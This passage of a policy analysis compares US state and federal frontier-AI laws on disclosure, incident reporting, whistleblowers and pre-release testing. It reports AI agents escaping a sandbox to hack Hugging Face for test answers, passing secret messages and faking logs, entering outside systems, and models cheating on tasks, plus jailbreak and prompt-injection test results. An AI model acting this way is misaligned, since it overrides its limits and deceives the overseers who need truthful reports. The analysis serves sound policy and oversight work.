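Large developers must also send the government a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California, the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing. The FRONTIER Act has the same three-month default, but a different schedule would need the Under Secretary's agreement. The summaries are confidential under both texts, though state attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal ones.

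The bill would also create a register of large developers. A privately held company would have to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it and everyone who held such a stake in the past five years. A publicly traded company would have to name only owners of 50% or more. Commerce would publish the list of registered companies but wouldn't have to publish their owners.

The forum post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* supports the register as a way to find out who is working at frontier scale. But the register would miss laboratories with no revenue, because they don't count as large.

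New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows California's publication rules closely. Its confidential filings go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also collects ownership information from large developers.

### What companies can leave out

Some redactions clearly make sense. A transparency report that included the laboratory questions a model answered correctly would provide some of the help the developer was trying to stop the model from giving. A precise description of the filter that blocks such questions would make the filter easier to evade.

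| | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | The same, plus the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" |
| What the public learns about a redaction | Its character and justification, as far as the reason for it allows | Its character and justification |
| What happens to the full text | The developer keeps the redacted information for five years | The developer keeps it for five years and sends the Under Secretary a full copy |

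The federal bill's additional ground for redaction, "risk-prevention mechanisms", could cover nearly everything a company does to make its model safe, which is most of what a reader would want to know. The bill partly makes up for this by giving the government the full text, so a company would have to defend its redactions to an official who can see what is missing. The Under Secretary may set standards for the justifications but doesn't have to. In California, nobody outside the company routinely sees the full text. The Attorney General would have to suspect something first and then use ordinary investigative powers to get it.

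Withholding information is hardest to police when a company claims the information is a trade secret. A company could argue that its test methods give it a commercial advantage, and sometimes that will be true. But without the methods, an outsider can't tell whether a reassuring result means the model is safe or the test was easy.

### False and missing statements

SB 53 prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The rule isn't limited to the required documents, so it could apply to a blog post or a chief executive's interview. A large developer also can't mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

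The FRONTIER Act's rule is much narrower. It covers only the transparency report, and only if the developer *knowingly* makes an inaccurate statement or conveys a false impression. It also has a good-faith exemption, though a knowing falsehood is unlikely to qualify. The rule doesn't cover false claims in the framework, although the developer might be liable for failing to do what the framework promised. A false filing to Commerce could be a crime under the general federal statute on lying to the government.

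The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, which applies to false statements, missing documents and failures to follow the framework. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state laws don't treat each day as a new violation, so a report that is 30 days late would probably count as one. The FRONTIER Act does count days:

$1 million × 30 days = $30 million for each violation

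The bill's maximum penalty of $30 million would take 60% of the past three years' revenue from a developer that just passes the $50 million revenue test. For a developer at the $5 billion threshold for the "very large" tier, the figure is 0.6%. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $30 million in about 13 hours, and California's $1 million in under half an hour.

So the federal penalty would be a serious threat to a start-up but a modest cost for the leading companies, especially as a court could set it below the maximum. If a company expected to earn $100 million by releasing a model a month early, paying the maximum for a late report would still leave it $70 million ahead, though several violations at once would multiply the daily amount. The bill's injunctions probably matter more to such a company. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in,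 could ask a court to order compliance, and a company that defied the order would risk contempt.

### AI systems that help build new models

Developers increasingly use their models to write code and run the experiments that produce the next model. *Recursive self-improvement* is the stage at which AI systems do this with little human involvement. One concern is that mistakes or bad behaviour could pass from one model to the next before anyone notices. Another is that progress could become too fast for outsiders to follow. California's confidential filings cover risks from companies' internal use of their models, but a company doesn't have to include how much of its research its models do.

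Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit duties on recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Broadband Breakfast reported that only her outline was public on 29 November. Neither account specifies what a developer would have to measure, how often it would report, or whether the public would see the figures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revision as the least prescriptive of three major frontier AI bills, so it may leave many of these choices to the regulator.

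An earlier bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, gives a better idea of what such reporting might involve. Whitesides and Rep. Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it in August, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. The bill would let CAISI ask developers for internal figures on AI-assisted development, including estimates of how much work their systems complete without human review and how they calculated those estimates. CAISI would also test whether models can do AI research on their own. Harrigan's office said participation would remain voluntary, so a company with something alarming to report could decline to participate. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed making disclosure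 mandatory.

The calculation method matters because it can greatly change the figure a company reports. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 experiments in a month, and AI agents design and run 600 of them with nobody checking. If those 600 use only 5% of the computing power, the company could report that 60% of its research is automated, or 5%. The share of code written by AI, another popular measure, doesn't distinguish a company whose engineers read every line from one where nobody does.

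Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether recursive self-improvement includes using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. He doubts that anyone could tell what a ban would prohibit without a clear definition. This is a strong objection to a ban but a weaker one to disclosure, because an overly broad reporting rule produces extra paperwork rather than stopping useful research. Starting with several rough measures and dropping the uninformative ones seems a sensible way for regulators to arrive at a definition.

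### What disclosure has produced so far

The best-known measure of openness in the AI industry is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, published since 2023 by researchers at Stanford and other universities. It scores companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their training data sources, how much computing power they use and how people use their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues) found that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall probably comes from changes to the indicators and the set of companies, so the lower average doesn't mean that a typical company became a third less open.

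That edition came out in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it can serve as a baseline but can't show the law's effects. It is an imperfect baseline because companies scored lowest on training data, computing, and the use and effects of their models after release. SB 53 requires little disclosure about any of these, so a company could comply fully with the law and still get a low score.

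Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues looked more directly at safety plans in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), grading twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies put a number on how much risk they would accept or specified what capabilities would make them pause development. These frameworks also predate SB 53, and the criteria reflect the researchers' view of what a good plan contains. But SB 53 doesn't require companies to set a numerical risk limit or specify what capabilities would trigger a pause, so there is little reason to think the law led them to do so.

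The first public dispute over compliance came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for such models, and that the company hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that it meant the requirement to apply only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that its tests suggested this one couldn't. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The accusation has led to no publicly known penalty.

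The Midas Project could make its accusation only because it could compare the framework with the system card. But the dispute was about what an ambiguous sentence meant, and the company that wrote the sentence was also the first to interpret it.

### Whether publication makes models safer

Publication probably does little unless the documents are accurate, someone capable reads them, and the company faces consequences for a bad one.

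The false-statement rules deter outright lies, and employees or auditors may expose some of the lies that remain. Selective testing is harder to deal with. A company can mislead readers by truthfully reporting that its model did badly on a virology test when the test was poorly designed or the testers gave up early. California's ban on misleading statements might cover an extreme case, but in ordinary cases only someone who can run a better test will find the problem.

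The second premise looks fairly plausible. System cards are long and technical (Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, ran to about 120 pages), so few members of the public will read one, but a few researchers, journalists and state lawyers can read them on everyone's behalf, as the Midas Project did. Business customers also have a reason to read them, and Tam, in *United States*, advises these customers to check their contracts with developers in light of the new safety and reporting duties. The FRONTIER Act would make companies easier to compare by requiring a machine-readable format. Still, specialist readers can only use what developers publish, and heavy redactions would hurt them most.

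Research on other industries shows how much depends on the third premise. Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that when the US government first published companies' toxic emissions in 1989, the share prices of the firms named fell. The effect of restaurant hygiene grades is less certain. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20% after Los Angeles County made restaurants display their grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader's *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) re-examined the data and concluded that the effect disappeared after accounting for a salmonella outbreak that had inflated the earlier figures. A letter grade is much easier to read than a hundred-page report from an AI developer, so its lack of a clear effect on illness is a reason not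 to expect a great deal from such reports.

SB 53 penalises AI developers for breaking their own frameworks, but not for writing weak ones. A company that promises to delay any model that exceeds a certain score breaks the law if it releases one anyway, while a company that promises only to "consider appropriate measures" can legally release the same model. A careful lawyer would advise the first company to write more like the second next time, so the law may make frameworks vaguer over time, even as it makes companies more likely to follow them.

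Supporters can reply that vagueness also hurts a company, since employees, customers and journalists can see which companies refuse to commit themselves. This is probably true to some extent, but less so if all the leading companies become vague together. The federal bill's minimum requirements are a better answer, because they would stop a company from avoiding liability by promising nothing. They would also move the bill beyond pure disclosure, since the government would decide part of what a safety plan must contain.

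Publication can do some good even if outsiders pay little attention. A company that has to write down its thresholds has to choose them before it knows how its model will score, when there is less pressure to move them. Staff who object to a release can then point to a rule that management approved. These benefits are hard to measure and depend on the thresholds being specific.

### The free-speech objection

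The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, as well as its power to silence them. A developer could argue that a law requiring it to publish its views on catastrophic risk is unconstitutional. The strength of that argument depends mostly on which standard a court applies.

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most such requirements. They apply an intermediate test to other rules on commercial speech, which requires a substantial government interest and a reasonably close fit between the rule and that interest. Outside commercial speech, courts usually apply strict scrutiny to compelled statements.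 The government must then show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it often loses.

Two decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California pose a particular problem for SB 53. *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a state law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, and to plan how to reduce the risk. The court applied strict scrutiny and held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional, partly because it made companies give opinions on a contested subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court reached a similar conclusion about a law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech and disinformation. California later settled that case and agreed not to enforce the disputed provisions.

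The state can argue that SB 53 differs from those laws, which made companies describe their attitudes to lawful but offensive speech. The court feared that the state was indirectly pressuring companies to remove that speech. SB 53 is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the state can argue that no interest is more compelling than preventing mass deaths. A developer would answer that its model's output is also speech, and that the likelihood of a catastrophe is a contested opinion rather than an uncontroversial fact. The state's argument seems stronger, but *NetChoice* also involved a risk assessment and a plan to reduce the risk, so the state is far from certain to win.

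A dispute over another California law, AB 2013, shows how such a case might go. Since January 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources or owners, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. It has no compute threshold. xAI sued at the end of December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague. In March 2026 a federal district court refused to block the law while the case proceeded, finding that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. The ruling is preliminary and doesn't bind other courts.

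AB 2013 is also easier to defend than SB 53, since where a dataset came from is a matter of fact. The basic items in an SB 53 transparency report, such as release dates and supported languages, are similarly safe. The risk assessments and the framework are more open to challenge because they require judgment. If a court struck down only those parts, developers would still have to publish a report with every model, but it would not have to include any information about catastrophic risk.

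## Reporting safety incidents and protecting employees who speak up

Incident reports cover things that have already gone wrong, while frameworks and transparency reports describe what a developer expects from its models. All three state laws and the FRONTIER Act require developers to report a *critical safety incident* to the government, but the state laws define the term so narrowly that it may not cover the best-known AI incident of 2026.

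### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois define safety incidents identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The federal bill covers the same four kinds of event but omits two of the states' conditions.

| Event | The three state laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Reportable |
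| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | Reportable | Reportable |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Only outside a test designed to elicit this, and only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as the states |

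The injury condition makes little sense for stolen weights, because copying a file doesn't injure anyone. If the stolen model later helps someone make a poison, the injury may come a year later in another country, and the developer may never learn that its model was involved. Under the state laws, a developer could know that a foreign intelligence service had its best model and still have no duty to report the theft. California's legislators narrowed the definition late in the process, through amendments that limited incidents largely to those causing actual harm, according to an analysis for the State Assembly.

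Loss of control works the same way. Suppose an agent ignores its developer's commands for two days and wipes a hospital chain's billing records, at a cost of $40 million. Nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion, so state law would require a report only if the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the last row describes. The federal bill would require a report for the loss of control alone.

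Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act defines "loss of control". This matters less in California, because the injury condition excludes minor cases. The federal bill has no such condition, so the phrase could cover anything from an agent that deletes the wrong folder to one that resists shutdown. The bill lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security ask for more information in reports and set procedures for them, but doesn't expressly let the Under Secretary define the term. Lau and colleagues note that Rep. Trahan's planned revision would expand incident reporting, but they don't explain how.

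### Deadlines, recipients and confidentiality

| Text | Deadline | Who receives the report | What others can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from the state's public records law; yearly anonymized summary from January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts for a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report from January 2028 |
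| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | Yearly report from January 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours after the developer has facts for a reasonable belief | Under Secretary; state attorneys general who opt in | Yearly anonymized report to Congress and the president from January 2028 |

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) gives the Illinois deadline for reporting incidents. A statement by the Illinois Senate Democrats lists who receives the reports, and a brief by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, gives the date of the first yearly report. The three state texts and the federal bill all shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In California, New York and the federal bill, that urgent report goes to the police or a similar authority.

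A reporting deadline's starting point can matter more than its length. Suppose a developer has good grounds on 3 March to believe that it lost control of a model and someone was hurt, but does not confirm this until 20 March. New York and the federal bill would require a report by 6 March. California's deadline would be 4 April if "discovering" an incident means confirming it.

California requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The developer may add details later, but SB 53 doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services its own power to demand them. The office and the Attorney General can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The New York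 State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* claims that the RAISE Act gives wider access to incident reports than SB 53 does.

A developer might not have to send the same report to every government. California can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and developers can then comply with SB 53's incident rules by following that federal rule. New York has a similar provision, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

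### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. It had been testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without instructions to do so. Some of them ran on a model that OpenAI hadn't released. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its test.

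Of the four texts, only SB 53 was in force. The intrusion caused no known injuries, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met all three conditions of the deception clause.

First, the agents must have deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was uncertain, because public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evidence became stronger in late August, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research published an investigation. They found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Faking a log is hard to describe as anything but deceiving the people who rely on it.

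The deception must also have happened outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior". This excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, so the condition was probably met, although KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The last condition, that the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest. Arnold and Llerena argue that nearly every gain in capability raises the risk somewhat, and that an intrusion with limited damage is far from mass death or a billion-dollar loss. But an event can reveal a greater risk of catastrophe without coming close to one itself. SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks as one route to catastrophe. About 700 agents joined an attack that nobody had requested, and some of the agents involved hid their activity.

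California has taken the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". But he spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings, so his answer doesn't settle whether the faked logs change that conclusion.

If New York's and Illinois's laws had been in force, they would have raised the same doubts about deception and risk and left less time to resolve them.

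The FRONTIER Act would almost certainly have required a report, because agents that leave a closed test and attack another company are out of their developer's control in the ordinary sense of the words. The report would have been due by 24 July at the latest, counting from OpenAI's announcement, and possibly much earlier, since OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. OpenAI could argue that it lost control of some running copies rather than of the model itself, but the clause would cover very little under that reading.

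Similar events have followed. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations, and Meta also disclosed an incident. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't require a report on any of these incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) also notes that the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents hadn't triggered the law.

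### The Medicare portal

AI agents gained access to a Medicare portal in Australia in June 2026, and the Australian government learned of it in September. Access to a health portal doesn't in itself injure anyone, so SB 53 would require a report only if there were evidence of physical harm or the deception clause applied. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have had 72 hours to report the incident if the agents were out of its control, but the case for a report would be weaker if a user had directed them to enter the portal.

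Even a prompt report might not have reached Australia, because reports under both texts go to American officials. Neither text requires the developer to warn the owner of the affected system, and SB 53 doesn't list foreign governments among the parties California can share a report with. Requiring developers to notify the victim would be simple and would probably do more immediate good than a longer report to a regulator.

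### What California has received, and the inquiries

It is not publicly known whether any developer has reported an incident to California. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page, run by the state's Office of Emergency Services, has a confidential portal for developers and the public but gives no count of reports. The office's first summary is due on 1 January 2027. In August, the state's page for tracking reports to the legislature, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed none as filed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The summary may not clear this up, because there are so few frontier developers that the office can't describe one or two incidents in much detail without identifying the company.

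Most of what is known about the Hugging Face intrusion comes from the companies and from investigators to whom OpenAI gave access. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

Government inquiries could go further. California Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation. In September, Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened a Senate inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios. On 30 September, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that this inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

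Senate committees and the FTC can both compel companies to hand over documents, which California's emergency office can't do under SB 53. But neither kind of inquiry can replace routine reporting, because someone must first know there is something to investigate. Republicans, including Hawley, will lose control of Senate committees in January. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats have signalled that their own oversight will cover how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

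### How wide the definition should be

The basic argument for a wide definition is that governments need to hear about warning signs before a disaster. If only mass casualties trigger a report, officials will already know about the event from the news. Arnold and Llerena add that the current reporting conditions are circular. A developer has to determine whether a model was deceptive, or whether an incident points to a greater catastrophic risk, before it knows whether it must report. Often nobody can tell until someone has investigated.

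Voluntary disclosure also puts companies that report incidents at a disadvantage. OpenAI and Anthropic received harsh publicity for incidents they had disclosed themselves, while a rival that kept quiet about a similar event would have received none. Mandatory reporting would remove some of that disadvantage, provided someone can detect companies that stay silent.

The main objection to a wide definition is that it would bury officials in trivial reports. If a developer ran two million agent tasks a month, and in one of every thousand the agent did something its instructions forbid, counting each as a loss of control would require 2,000 reports a month, or about 67 a day. This scenario is plausible given METR's finding, cited by Arnold and Llerena, that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot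 of a fake version instead. METR would want to know about that, but an emergency agency would probably have little use for the report.

A large number of reports can be useful. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others in aviation file roughly 100,000 a year with a confidential system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration, and analysts use them to find hazards that no single report would reveal. But that system has had decades to develop, and its analysts know what a dangerous runway approach looks like. AI regulators would start with much less experience.

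Legal exposure is a more serious worry. A developer that reports a loss of control within 72 hours is putting an admission in writing before it fully understands what happened. The report might reveal that the developer broke its own framework, which is punishable in California, and a victim's lawyers would want to see it. California exempts the report from public records requests, but that doesn't necessarily keep it out of a lawsuit. According to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), New York's governor tried to reduce the problem by letting companies distinguish what they controlled from what third parties controlled.

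Congress's 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure keeps companies' incident reports out of evidence in court and exempts them from freedom-of-information requests. The FRONTIER Act's reporting section limits who in government can read a report but has no comparable protection against lawsuits. Adding that protection would remove a good reason for companies to interpret the definition of an incident as narrowly as possible. It should cover only the report itself, so that a company can't shield the underlying facts by including them in the report.

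Arnold and Llerena would address over-reporting by matching the reporting burden to the event. A developer could send a brief notice while it deals with the problem and a fuller account later, and could report less serious events periodically in aggregate. Regulators could also adjust the categories as they learn which reports are useful. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) likewise argues that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

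OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, has proposed amending SB 53 to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The Hugging Face intrusion closely fits that description, but an agent that took over its own developer's systems would not. The sentence Engadget quotes is also about monitoring, not reporting. Monitoring still matters, because a company that must report only what it discovers has a reason not to look closely.

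The federal definition seems better than the states'. Weight theft and loss of control are rare and serious enough to report even when nobody is hurt, as long as regulators define loss of control sensibly. They could, for example, count only cases where a model affects systems outside the developer's test environment or where the developer can't promptly stop the model. This would have covered the Hugging Face incident but not the fake screenshot.

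### Whistleblower protection

However an incident is defined, the developer usually learns of it first and decides whether it qualifies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on media reports, employee tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the policy after the reports. SB 53 now bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks, and from retaliating against those who do.

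SB 53 protects *covered employees*, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who comes across alarming logs probably isn't covered, and neither is an outside contractor who tests models. The Assembly analysis shows that late amendments removed contractors. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 also protects safety staff who report a danger that breaks no law.

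That danger must be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk. An employee can also report a violation of SB 53. In both cases, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report is true, but is protected even if it turns out to be wrong. The law protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues in safety roles who have authority to deal with the problem. It doesn't list journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives incident reports.

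If a company fires an employee who made a report, the employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the firing. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have fired the person anyway. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case is pending and can make it pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give each person who makes a report monthly updates, and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any who are accused.

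New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law, which already covers former employees and independent contractors. Illinois's SB 315 includes employee protections, according to its sponsor's statement.

At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including a developer's staff, report an incident confidentially to the Commerce Department. The section that creates this channel doesn't prohibit retaliation against staff who report. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Sen. Chuck Grassley (R-Iowa) introduced in May 2025, would prohibit it.

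| | California SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and independent contractors generally |
| What they can report | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Violations of federal law involving AI; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal the technology |
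| To whom | Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, certain colleagues | Federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, superiors |
| Remedy | Court order against retaliation, legal fees, other remedies under state law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees, first through the Labor Department and then in court |

Grassley's bill will lapse with the others on 3 January. Its broader list of dangers would matter in a case like Hugging Face. Suppose an OpenAI safety employee had wanted to tell the Attorney General about the intrusion before the company did. If state officials are right that the intrusion wasn't reportable, the company's silence broke no incident-reporting rule. To be protected under state law, the employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe either that the officials were wrong or that the agents posed a specific danger of catastrophe.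 Under the federal bill, the company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety would have been enough.

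## Testing models before release

Pre-deployment testing evaluates a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its release. It is meant to find danger earlier than incident reports, which come after something has gone wrong.

Developers already test their own models, choosing the questions and grading the answers themselves. A government agency can also test a model with its own questions if the developer consents, but the developer still decides what to do about the result. Congress could go further and make testing a legal condition of release, though such a law might not require the model to pass.

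### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older ones to fit the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let CAISI evaluate models before release, test them again afterwards and do joint research with the companies. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities.

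Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of a model with safeguards reduced or removed. If a tester asks a model with its safeguards in place how to make a virus more infectious and it refuses, the tester can't tell whether it could have answered. A criminal who later finds a way around the refusal will get whatever answer the model can give.

The announcement doesn't mention a minimum testing period, a duty to submit every new model or any power to delay a release. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since August 2024, some on models that were still unreleased.

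CAISI's position is fragile. No statute protects it, and the administration pushed out one director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI is also short of money, with an appropriation of $15 million, compared with the $100 million a year proposed in the June draft bill, according to a document from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). If each of the five companies submitted six models a year, CAISI would have at most $500,000 per model, with nothing left for foreign models or research into better tests. At $100 million, it would have about $3.3 million per model.

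### Two published evaluations

CAISI has published few of its evaluations in any detail. One of the clearest is from December 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. The institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 before release. To test the model's cybersecurity skills, the American team gave it 40 publicly available hacking challenges. In such challenges, the model gets a target system and a set of software tools, and succeeds if it finds a piece of text hidden behind the system's defences.

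The o1 model solved 18 of the 40 challenges (45%), while the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). The o1 model solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three cryptography problems that none of them had. These results are useful for measuring progress, but 40 challenges is a small sample, and the usual margin of error on a score of 45% would be about 15 percentage points either way. A government also can't judge from the score alone whether the model is dangerous, since that depends on how the challenges compare with breaking into a real hospital or power company.

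In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, using OpenAI and Anthropic models for comparison. DeepSeek had already published the weights, so CAISI could run the models on its own servers without the company's consent. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

CAISI also tested how easily an outsider could misuse the models. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In a separate test, they hid malicious instructions in material an agent had to read for its task, such as an email. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on the American models.

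These differences are much larger than the one on the hacking challenges, and they concern behaviour rather than ability. A single "safety score" would be hard to interpret, because a model can be worse at hacking than another and still be easier to misuse. Since the DeepSeek models were already public, the results could warn users but couldn't delay the release.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

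Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a separate route for testing. Many summaries misdescribe it, so the wording matters. The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and the relevant part, section 3, works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the government's main electronic intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency have 60 days to set up the system.
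2. They develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a *covered frontier model*.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is developing meets that threshold.
4. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
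5. The developer and the government may work together to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a wider shift from safety, including alignment with human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. CAISI's own testing goes beyond the order by also covering biological and chemical risks.

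The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, not before public release, as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) has it. Suppose a developer plans to release a model to selected banks and utilities on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November. The government could have access from 1 September, 61 days before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would also meet the terms. An earlier draft specified 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

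Section 3 doesn't require developers to take part, and the order states that the section doesn't authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and the president could still sign a different order.

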